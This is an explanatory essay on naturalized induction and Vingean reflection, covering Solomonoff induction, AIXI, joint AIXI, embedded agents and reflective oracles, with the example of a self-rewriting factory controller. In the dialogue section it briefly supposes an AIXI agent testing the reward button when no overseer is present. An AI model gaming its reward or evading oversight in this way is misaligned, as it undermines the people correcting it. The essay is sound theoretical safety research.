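# Naturalized Induction and Vingean Reflection: Two Open Problems for Self-Modifying Agents and What Their Difficulty Shows

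## Self-modifying agents and the two problems

Naturalized induction and Vingean reflection are two open problems in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents using logic, probability and decision theory. Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a reasoner that learns about the world while treating itself and its data as parts of that world. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent, such as one's own successor, whose exact actions one cannot predict, and the open problem is how to do it reliably. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, posed both problems between 2013 and 2015. An agent that can change how it reasons faces both at once.

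### Agents, successors and self-modification

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A chess program that searches through possible moves and plays the one it rates best is an agent in this sense, while a thermostat hardly qualifies because it responds to the temperature without forecasting anything. Theorists usually represent an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an action could have several outcomes, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

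Suppose a program called the controller runs a factory by reading gauges, opening valves and scheduling machines. Its utility function gives one point for every good part that leaves the loading dock and subtracts 10,000 points if the acid tank overflows. Running the line fast would yield 500 parts today with a 1% chance of an overflow, for an expected score of 500 − 100 = 400. Running it slowly would yield 420 parts with no such risk, so the controller runs it slowly.

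The controller itself runs on a computer in a cabinet on the factory floor, and it can write a new version of its own planning code to that computer's disk and restart. This is an example of self-modification, in which an agent changes its own code, parameters or hardware. Some such agents already exist. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, builds on coding agents that edit their own codebases.

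A successor is whatever agent acts after the change, whether newly built or the old one with altered code. The two cases belong together because the controller makes the same comparison in both, between a future in which its present code works the valves tomorrow and one in which the new code does. The effect on the acid tank is the same whether the new code sits on the old disk or in a second computer across the hall. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the general point that, for an agent inside its world, the future self is one more part of the environment, so building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals steady are fundamentally the same task.

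The equivalence also applies to an agent that learns without rewriting its code, because it will act differently next year and has to plan around that later self. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, also includes a chess player's decision to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, and it would not take the extra minute if it expected to spend it looking for ways to lose.

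### The two problems in the factory

To judge the rewrite, the controller needs a model of the factory, including the cabinet that holds its own computer. The computer draws power, gives off heat and stops if the cooling fails. The controller's data are physical too. When the acid gauge reads 80, that reading exists as a pattern of charges in a memory chip, and the rewrite may change where the pattern sits or how the machine encodes it. A good model would therefore have to describe the factory and also identify which physical events in it are the controller's own observations. A claim that identifies them is called a bridge hypothesis. The standard theories of learning from data have no place for bridge hypotheses. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) explains that this is because a reasoner in those theories cannot treat its own computations as processes in the world. Naturalized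 induction is the search for a theory in which it can. Such a theory would have to give the controller some way to learn that it is the thing in the cabinet, and to work out what follows from that. It would not have to give the controller complete self-knowledge, since a full self-model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end, as Bensinger also notes.

Even if the controller has all this and an excellent model of the factory, the second problem remains. The new code is supposed to plan better than the old, so the controller cannot approve it by working out what it would do in every situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, observe that a parent agent able to do this would already know all its successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello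 Herreshoff had named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict minds that surpass theirs. The obstacle can simply be the amount of work involved. The controller might be able to trace the new code's choices for a single morning, but not for ten years, and the rewrite was meant to save that work.

People often trust in this way. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, did not know what moves it would make, but Yudkowsky points out that they had good grounds to believe it would try to win because they understood how it searched. Demski and Garrabrant mention a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and leaves the individual steps to a later self. The controller needs a similar belief that the acid will stay in the tank whatever valve settings the new code picks. Its position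 is unusual because the new code reasons much as it does, by the same standards of evidence. This similarity causes the difficulty in formal versions of the problem, although one would expect it to help.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

MIRI's researchers defined naturalized induction by contrast with a theory Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In his setting, a reasoner receives one bit per turn from its environment and must predict the next. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, breaks this set-up into three choices: which environments are possible, how to score predictions, and how much weight to give each environment. Solomonoff allows any environment that a computer program could generate. The score penalises a reasoner for assigning low probability to the bit it then receives. Simpler programs get more weight, following Ockham's razor.

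Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for this problem. It begins with every program there is, throws out each one whose output disagrees with the data so far, and predicts according to the weight of those that remain. One formula gives that weight:

$$M(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *x* is the string of bits observed so far, say 1101, *q* is a program, also a string of bits, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the summation sign, *U*(*q*) = *x*…, limits the sum to programs whose output begins with *x*. The length of *q* in bits is *ℓ*(*q*), so a 10-bit program has weight 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program has weight of about one in a million. A program's weight is also the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The sign Σ means that these weights are added up, and *M*(*x*)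 is the total. The probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1), the total weight of programs whose output begins with *x* followed by 1, divided by *M*(*x*).

As a toy case, suppose the bits report whether a float switch in the controller's water tank is up, and only two programs match the data so far. One is 3 bits long and prints 1 next, and the other is 5 bits long and prints 0. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the probability of a 1 is (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/32), or 80%. The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out. The method is still a strong ideal, because Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution generates the bits.

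Running a factory requires choosing actions as well as making predictions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards, and the resulting agent is AIXI. Each turn, AIXI outputs an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. The sum keeps its form, but the condition under it becomes *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ, which means that program *q*, when given the actions from turns 1 to *m*, must print exactly those observations and rewards. AIXI looks ahead to a fixed horizon, weighs every possible future by this sum, and assumes that it will choose the best action at each later turn. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, observes the result, and recalculates. The reward takes the place of a utility function, but a utility function can rate what happens in the factory, while AIXI's reward is only another signal it receives.

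AIXI is uncomputable, like the method inside it, although Soares notes that computable approximations have given interesting results. More important here, the programs *q* take actions as input, but none of them computes the thing that chooses those actions. Theorists call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter; Demski and Garrabrant prefer "dualistic". They compare it to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game through a screen, affects it through a controller and never has to think about himself. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. She is an embedded agent, and so is any program running in a cabinet. If AIXI were put in that cabinet, it would have no hypothesis in which a power cut ends its own thinking.

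Soares says that a theory of naturalized induction must make the same three choices as in the Cartesian case, but for a reasoner like Emmy, and that each is harder. The possible environments should include only those that run the reasoner's own algorithm somewhere inside them, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. It is also unclear whether an agent should score higher for building itself a new sensor or for making its surroundings duller and so easier to predict. The preference for simplicity has to apply to whole worlds with a reasoner in them, rather than to sources of bits.

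### Proof, consistency and Gödel's second theorem

Vingean reflection has a different formal background. Much of the early work explores a policy of accepting new code only with a mathematical proof that the code is safe. The controller might adopt this policy if a mistaken rewrite could ruin the factory.

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference for deriving further statements from them. Both must be explicit enough for a machine to check whether any given statement is an axiom and whether a rule permits any given step. A proof is a finite sequence of statements that passes this check, and a statement is provable in the system if some proof ends with it. A statement that is unprovable in one system may be provable in another, if only because the second has it as an axiom. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole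 numbers. It can also express claims about machines and programs, because these can be encoded as numbers. Soares and Fallenstein describe a contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes, and there is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly if the ball comes out of the top chute. Similarly, there could be a sentence that is true exactly if the controller's new code never issues the command to open valve 4 when the gauge reads above 90.

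A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By elementary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so it would prove both that the new code is safe and that it is not. Anyone who relies on a system's proofs therefore relies on its consistency.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about what formal systems cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the second as the result that a consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it does not rule out a convincing argument for consistency from outside the system. One can also add "this system is consistent" as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system proves the consistency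 of the old one but still cannot prove its own.

Suppose the controller's new code will open a valve only after it has found a proof, in some system *F*, that doing so is safe. The controller also works in *F*. To approve the new code without foreseeing each decision, it would like to prove that whatever *F* proves is true. But that would include *F*'s consistency, which *F* cannot prove. Soares and Fallenstein describe the argument that fails: my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. A person would accept this argument without a second look. Löb's theorem of 1955, a related result, shows exactly how far the problem extends.

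### Where the problems came from

MIRI presented both problems to the public in a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". Friendly AI is MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial. The second publication in the series, released in mid-2013, was a draft of about 20,000 words by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that approve successors much like themselves. It had been refined at two MIRI workshops. In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) warned that the draft might contain mathematical errors and said that the problem remained open for agents that reason with probabilities. Bensinger's posts on naturalized induction followed later that year. According to a note beneath *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Yudkowsky wrote his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours, and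 Bensinger then worked them into a readable series, to use as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

MIRI's 2014 research agenda restated the two as technical problems, alongside decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows), on the view that some theory should be developed before machines smarter than people are built. Longer treatments followed in January 2015. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Soares's paper on world-models as the fifth of six. The fourth was a paper on Vingean reflection by Fallenstein and Soares. In its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* on that paper, they grant that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of reasoning abstractly about an agent.

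The current grouping comes from *Embedded Agency*, which appeared online in 2018 and as a paper in 2019. Demski and Garrabrant put naturalized induction under "embedded world-models", the question of how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. They put Vingean reflection under "robust delegation", the question of how an agent can hand its goals to something more capable. They treat these, along with decision theory and the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it, as aspects of a single difficulty, which is that nobody has a theory of agents like Emmy comparable to the one AIXI provides for Alexei.

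Some readers have drawn conclusions from the difficulty of these two problems. It may show that researchers do not yet understand what an agent is, or it may instead count against the view that an agent has a fixed goal separate from everything it learns. Another argument is that a system unable to establish that its successor is trustworthy would hesitate to build one, which would make runaway self-improvement less likely. These inferences are hard to reconcile, and each draws a claim about real agents from a puzzle about idealised reasoners. What, if anything, does the difficulty tell us about how agents are, or will be, designed?

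## Naturalized induction: why a reasoner outside its world cannot model itself

### What a solution would have to provide

A naturalized reasoner has to treat itself and its data as parts of the world. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* adds that it has to treat its hypotheses the same way. The controller's model of the factory would therefore also have to contain the hypothesis that the acid tank is nearly full, as another pattern of charge in the cabinet.

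Soares wants a formula as well, on the pattern of Solomonoff's problem. There, a predictor *A* faces a program *M* that prints bits. At each turn *A* earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A forecast of 80% for the right bit earns ln 0.8, about −0.22, and a forecast of 10% earns −2.30, so a perfect score is zero. The overall score is

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

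where *S* with the subscript *M* is the total that *A* earns against *M*, and ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of *M* in bits.

Nobody has written the corresponding formula for a predictor inside *M*. The score above is defined for an *A* that stays the same from one forecast to the next, but a world that contains the predictor can change it between forecasts. The sum would also have to include the actual universe. Physics looked Newtonian for centuries, and Soares does not want a definition of good learning that commits the learner to the physics of 2015 or assumes that a Turing machine could generate our world.

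Three separate difficulties explain why the formula is missing. The reasoner does not appear in its own hypotheses, has no adjustable link between its observations and a physical model, and cannot represent damage or changes to itself.

### Absent from its own hypotheses

Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* stresses that AIXI depends on it too. If the reasoner is part of the environment, the assumption can hold only if some hypothesis contains the reasoner.

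No hypothesis in Solomonoff induction can model the inductor itself, because every hypothesis is a program and Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. For any computable predictor *P*, there is a program that runs *P* on the bits so far and then prints whichever bit *P* rated less likely. *P* never gives more than 50% to the bit that comes next, however many bits it has seen. A Solomonoff inductor would learn to predict these bits, because the program that prints them is among its hypotheses. No computable predictor can therefore do what Solomonoff induction does.

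AIXI's official class of hypotheses is a little wider. It includes every lower semicomputable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer can approximate with estimates that rise toward the true values, even if nobody can tell how close they are. AIXI is not lower semicomputable either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when an AIXI's environment includes a second AIXI, the true environment therefore lies outside the class it considers.

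One might hope to fix this with a stronger machine. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why that fails. Suppose the predictor gets an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle. If the hypotheses may use the oracle too, the best predictor for the enlarged class is again too hard to compute with that oracle. This holds for every oracle that gives fixed answers. (Reflective oracles escape by answering some questions at random.)

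A weaker machine does no better. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs below a certain length and runs each for a limited number of steps per turn. Suppose the limits are 20 bits and 1,000 steps. There are about a million such programs, so the inductor needs about a billion steps per turn. Any world that contains the inductor must run at least that many, but each of the inductor's hypotheses can run only 1,000. The inductor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. Raising the limits doesn't help, because it also lengthens the inductor's own running time.

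This result is weaker than it may sound. A person can think about a galaxy without containing one, and the bounded inductor could still have a useful rough model of its own computer as a warm box that hums and draws power. But it loses the convergence guarantee of Solomonoff's theorem, which applies when the truth is among the reasoner's hypotheses, because an embedded reasoner's hypotheses never include the full truth.

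### Two bridges in a world of eight cells

Suppose a world consists of eight cells in a row, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every tick, the whole pattern moves one place to the right, and the value in the eighth cell moves to the first. A reasoner receives one bit per tick from one of the cells, which is its sensor. The reasoner knows the rule and the starting pattern, but it does not know which cell is the sensor or whether the wiring turns 0s into 1s.

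Its first three observations are 1, 0, 1. Two bridge hypotheses fit them:

| Tick | Cells 1 to 8 | Bridge A: cell 4, as it stands | Bridge B: cell 5, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns have the same physics but different predictions for tick 3. The physics alone yields no prediction, because it describes only a row of cells, not what anyone observes.

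If a cell's next value can depend on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, there are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify the rule. The starting pattern takes another eight. The bridge begins with a code for how to read a cell, where 0 means "as it stands", 10 means "reversed", and 11 is reserved for anything more elaborate. Three more bits pick out one of the eight cells. Bridge A therefore takes 4 bits and bridge B takes 5, for total description lengths of 20 and 21 bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so if these are the only two candidates, A has a probability of 2/3. The reasoner then expects a 1 at tick 3 with 67% confidence, and seeing a 0 instead would eliminate A.

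The reasoner has to penalize bridges for complexity. Otherwise it could pair any physics with a bridge that listed the observations one by one, and it would never learn anything about the row.

A Solomonoff inductor can handle this example. One of its programs simulates the row and prints cell 4, another simulates the row and prints the reverse of cell 5, and the inductor uses its data to decide between them. It fails if its own memory also occupies part of the row, say cell 6, which the moving pattern keeps overwriting. Both programs simulate the overwriting correctly, but neither can express that cell 6 is the memory the inductor is using to make the forecast. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) attributes this failure to a fixed bridge rule, which treats whatever a program prints as an observation and which no evidence can revise. Because of this rule, AIXI can consider only one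 account of how its data reach it, although it can consider any computable account of where they come from.

### The anvil

The standard illustration is a robot that destroys itself out of curiosity. Suppose engineers build a close approximation to AIXI, give it an arm and a camera, and reward it for scientific discoveries. It has no data on what an anvil would do to its own computer, so it drops one on the computer to find out.

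AIXI's formula shows what went wrong. Suppose the anvil falls at turn 50 and the agent plans up to turn 100. Every program *q* in AIXI's sum must take in an action for each turn from 51 to 100 and return an observation and a reward. Even if a program simulates the anvil, the cabinet and the fate of each chip in perfect detail, it still receives the action at turn 51 from outside the simulation, and AIXI still assumes that this action will be the best one available. The model leaves out the fact that the action depends on the chips. It is unclear what AIXI would predict instead. Bensinger suggests that it might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or to see it better with the lens out of the way.

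The mathematics does contain something that resembles death, because some programs stop printing. The forecasts for 0 and 1 can therefore add up to less than 100%. If they are 60% and 30%, the remaining 10% belongs to programs that stop. Mathematicians call a distribution with such a gap a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the gap can naturally be read as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. A program could stop printing exactly when the anvil lands. Bensinger replies to proposals of this kind that the agent could never have data that favours such a program, since an agent with data has not yet died. He expects the simplest program that fits an unbroken history to be one that keeps printing.

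He does allow exceptions. After the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor may well predict 2 and then endless zeros, which for practical purposes amounts to predicting death. But when the agent lifts the anvil, its record will be long and irregular, and every bad period in it will have eventually ended.

The problem extends beyond death. Soares describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The payoff therefore depends on both the action and how the agent arrived at it. A program *q* receives only the action, so it must return the same reward whether the agent stayed cool or overheated. No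 environment in Hutter's framework represents this game. The controller faces a similar problem whenever a long planning run warms the cabinet.

AIXI cannot model improvements to itself either. A faster processor would change which actions the controller picks from a given history, but AIXI's hypotheses cannot represent that change.

### Could a Cartesian learner discover its own body?

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue in which a fictional defender, Xia, argues that AIXI needs training, not a new theory. Xia suggests that engineers could lower its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil. Bensinger replies that this protects AIXI only from dangers the engineers recognise. AIXI would also notice that punishments come when a hand is near the reward button, and would test what happens when nobody is there.

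Xia has a better argument, which is that AIXI can learn about its own hardware because it considers every computable environment, including those with robot bodies. Engineers could tamper with the hardware in small, safe ways, for instance by holding a magnet to a fuse so that the right arm slows down. After enough of this, Xia argues, AIXI will have a correct model of its hardware and will not drop an anvil on itself.

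How far this works depends on where the tampering takes effect. The fuse affects the arm after the agent has chosen. If the agent sends "right arm, fast" and the arm moves slowly, a program can easily describe that. In the same way, AIXI could learn that a crushed fuse box makes every command useless, which is reason enough to protect the fuse box. Now suppose the magnet disturbs the processor, the part that matters most, so that the agent outputs "left" where it would have output "right". The history records "left" and the arm goes left, as every sensible hypothesis predicted for that command, so no hypothesis loses weight. AIXI learns nothing about the processor unless it also recomputes what it should have chosen and compares that with what it output.

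Bensinger's reply is similar. AIXI could perfectly predict the readings of a sensor aimed at its own memory chips and still calculate its future actions as though its memories were safe. It also could not learn from what happens to others, because it has no hypothesis on which it belongs to a class of similar things. A person who sees a falling weight kill someone else concludes that falling weights can kill people, including her.

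Xia then points out that any naturalized reasoner Bensinger could build would presumably be computable. It would therefore be one of AIXI's programs, and AIXI would come to rely on it if it predicted better. Bensinger answers that a program gains weight only by predicting observations. For every program that models the hardware correctly, he expects there to be a simpler one that fits the same past observations but makes the wrong prediction about the anvil.

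He asserts this without proof, and it is open to doubt. A program might produce its observations by simulating a camera. Once the anvil has flattened the camera, the program needs some instruction about what to print next, and an instruction to make up new pictures adds bits too. A program that stops printing may sometimes be shorter. The reply is much stronger for changes to the processor, where the true program and the false one can agree on every past observation.

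Bensinger also concedes that he has no finished replacement for AIXI. He suggests favouring simple lawful universes joined to the data by simple bridges. When Xia objects that this might turn out even worse once worked out mathematically, he calls the worry reasonable. He argues that something better must exist because humans do not drop anvils on their heads. This is weak evidence, because pain and inborn fears also keep people away from anvils, whatever they believe about their minds.

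### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace some of this argument with theorems. They study the most direct repair, which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and explain only the percepts it receives. In the repaired version, joint AIXI, the hypotheses explain both the actions and the percepts.

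Write the history as one sequence, *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂…, where *a* is an action and *e* is a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward. Let *ξ* be a universal distribution over such sequences, a weighted sum of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. If *h* is the history before turn *t*, the forecast for the next percept is

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

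Joint AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these forecasts. Its hypotheses also gain or lose weight by how well they predicted the agent's own actions. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and have predicted every percept equally well, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Joint AIXI then favours the first by nine to one, while ordinary AIXI still weights them equally. Wyeth and Hutter note that this amounts to a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent's choice counts as evidence about its world.

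Realizability fails here as well. Joint AIXI's choices come from a computation harder than anything in *ξ*, so no theorem guarantees that *ξ* will predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether *ξ* still learns to predict the percepts.

Their test environment is very simple. The action is one bit, there is no observation, and the reward equals the action, so the history is a string of doubled bits, such as 11 00 11 11 00. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly see the pattern. They also proved that the universal distribution never settles on it for some of these strings, though no program can generate the strings on which it fails. As Kusum explains, the construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose each free bit, the first of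 each pair, so that the probability of the correct copy is below 100% by at least a fixed margin infinitely often.

Wyeth and Hutter conclude that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. If it gave the correct percept only a 90% chance on 44 occasions, the probability of the whole run would be below 1%. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail this way. If the copying environment takes 10 bits to describe, ordinary AIXI gives it a weight of 1/1,024 from the start, so the probability it assigns to the correct run never falls below that.

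Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) explain in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that on these strings the forecasts for 0 and 1 keep adding up to less than 100%, so the lost probability does not go to the wrong bit. If the lost probability is read as the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI would keep assigning a real chance to its own imminent death in a world that only copies its last action.

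That explains why a small correction has such a large effect. Normalisation divides each forecast by the sum of the two, so 60% and 20% become 75% and 25%, and the gap disappears. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a second theorem of Lattimore and colleagues to show that normalised forecasts of the true percepts approach certainty, whatever actions the adversary picks. This holds in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, provided the percepts never stop. Lattimore and colleagues prove their theorem by collecting the programs that break the pattern and cutting each one off at its first mistake. The shortened programs then behave like messages whose end can be recognised from the message itself, and the share of all programs' weight that belongs to such messages approaches zero as the string grows.

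The last step of that proof relies on a theorem that Lattimore and colleagues knew only from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version. They proved convergence by another route for any pattern that a program can check, and quantified how slow it is. When a *k*-bit program generates a whole sequence, the errors of Solomonoff induction total at most about 0.69*k*. On doubled bits the total can be infinite even with normalisation, although the individual errors shrink towards zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also suspect that the failure without normalisation occurs only for some choices of universal distribution, in which case it would be weaker evidence about embedded agents in general.

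Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the good result extends to environments that involve chance. Kusum has settled the question for a predictor with a reflective oracle, but it is otherwise open.

The adversary does not settle whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would. In use, joint AIXI would pick its own actions. An agent that discovered that action 1 brings reward would presumably keep choosing it, and the universal distribution quickly learns to predict an unbroken run of 1s. The damaging sequences require actions tuned to the weak points in the forecasts. Joint AIXI does compute its actions from those forecasts, so we can't rule out such a sequence just because it is strange. But it chooses its actions to collect reward, and Wyeth and Hutter say that it may never produce a damaging sequence.

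## Proposals for a reasoner that is part of the world it models

Joint AIXI changes only what AIXI's hypotheses have to explain. Other proposals change more, such as the definition of an agent or the kind of machine a hypothesis may run on. A complete solution would let a reasoner include itself in its own hypotheses, learn which physical events are its observations, and foresee damage to itself. No proposal yet does all of this in a form a real computer could run.

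### An agent made of the world's own bits

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, reach their definition in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and rewrite both. At each turn the agent's code proposes its next version, and the environment determines which version appears. An infinitely fast outside computer still computes what the agent does. In the second step they remove that computer, so the environment does the agent's computing too. They picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent and is treated like any other.

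If *π*ₜ stands for the contents of the agent's tape at time *t*, the value of the tape's history before *t* is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here *ρ* is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into *π*ₜ, *u* is the utility of the history up to that point, and *γ*ₜ is a discount that gives later times less weight. The best agent is the initial tape *π*₁ with the highest value among all tapes up to some fixed length.

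AIXI chooses the best action at every turn, but Orseau and Ring's formula contains only one choice, the initial program. They say that only the programmers make a genuine choice. After that, the laws of the world determine how the tape changes.

Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as one pattern inside the square, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider arrives early in half of the possible worlds. A bare heart lasts 2 ticks in those worlds and 100 in the others, for an average of 51. A heart with a barrier around it lasts 80 ticks in both cases, so it is the better agent if we ignore the discount.

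This definition can handle the anvil case because *ρ* covers the agent along with everything else. If a program crushes its own computer, the laws of physics determine what happens to its tape, and the utility function scores the result. The same is true if the computer overheats or gets a faster processor.

But the definition does not require the agent to have hypotheses or observations, so it does not address the other two difficulties. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this for self-reference. Their rule scores every program by what would happen to it and selects the best, which may or may not model itself. This specifies what would count as success but not how to write the program, and engineers who try to write it face the problem again. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Fallenstein and Soares on a self-modifying agent of this kind, which can put off an important task forever if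 it reasons about its later versions in one naive way.

The definition also depends heavily on *ρ*. Once an environment can read an agent's code, no agent does well everywhere, because for each agent there is an environment that gives it nothing and rewards all the others. The ranking of agents therefore depends on which environments are likely. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution biased by what people know about the world, and admit that "we greatly lack insight" into the right one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that their framework has no equation for computing *ρ*, since it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. That seems right if the theory is supposed to guide design, though it does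 better as a statement of the goal.

### Oracles that may answer at random

The reflective oracle proposal keeps the reasoner and its hypotheses but changes the machines that both run on. A reasoner with an oracle that gives fixed answers still cannot predict other reasoners as powerful as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult it, which it does by answering some questions at random.

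The questions all have the same form: is the probability that machine *T* prints 1, given input *x*, greater than *p*? The machine may flip coins and may consult the oracle *O* as it runs. An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, state the two rules that the oracle must obey:

$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

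$$P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer either way or at random. Its answer is similarly unconstrained when *T* might run forever without printing anything.

Suppose a machine *C* queries the oracle about whether *C* prints 1 more than half the time, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, then *C* prints 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

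If *q* is below 1/2, *C* prints 1 more than half the time, so the first rule requires the oracle to answer yes every time, which would make *q* equal to 1. If *q* is above 1/2, *C* prints 0 more than half the time, so the second rule requires *q* to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be 1/2. *C* then prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither rule applies. By answering at random, the oracle avoids the error about *C* that an oracle with fixed answers would have to make.

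The oracle sometimes has to randomize its answers with odds other than 50-50. If *C* queries the oracle about whether *C* prints 1 more than 70% of the time, the oracle is consistent only if it answers yes 30% of the time, which makes *C* print 1 exactly 70% of the time.

It is easy to find probabilities that work for one contrary machine, but hard to find ones that work for all machines at once, including machines that make queries about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that such probabilities exist using a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

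An agent can also make decisions with this oracle. Suppose the controller expects a utility of 0.6 from opening a valve and 0.8 from leaving it shut. It asks the oracle whether a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2, or 40%, prints 1 more than half the time. The oracle must answer no, so the valve stays shut. The method still works if the result depends on a second controller that is asking the oracle about the first. The controllers don't have to simulate each other, which would lead to an endless loop. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, two such agents each show heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium.

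### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives both idealised reasoners access to a reflective oracle. The hypotheses are now all the machines that can consult this oracle. The reflective inductor finds each machine's forecast by asking the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is above 50%, then whether it is above 25% or 75%, and so on, so it never has to wait for a machine that might not finish. Because the inductor needs only the oracle and some coin flips, it is one of the machines in its own hypothesis class.

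An oracle machine can still print whichever bit the reflective inductor rates less likely, which is the trick that defeats every computable predictor. The inductor learns to give each bit a probability of 50%. This forecast is correct because the oracle then answers at random, which makes the bit random too.

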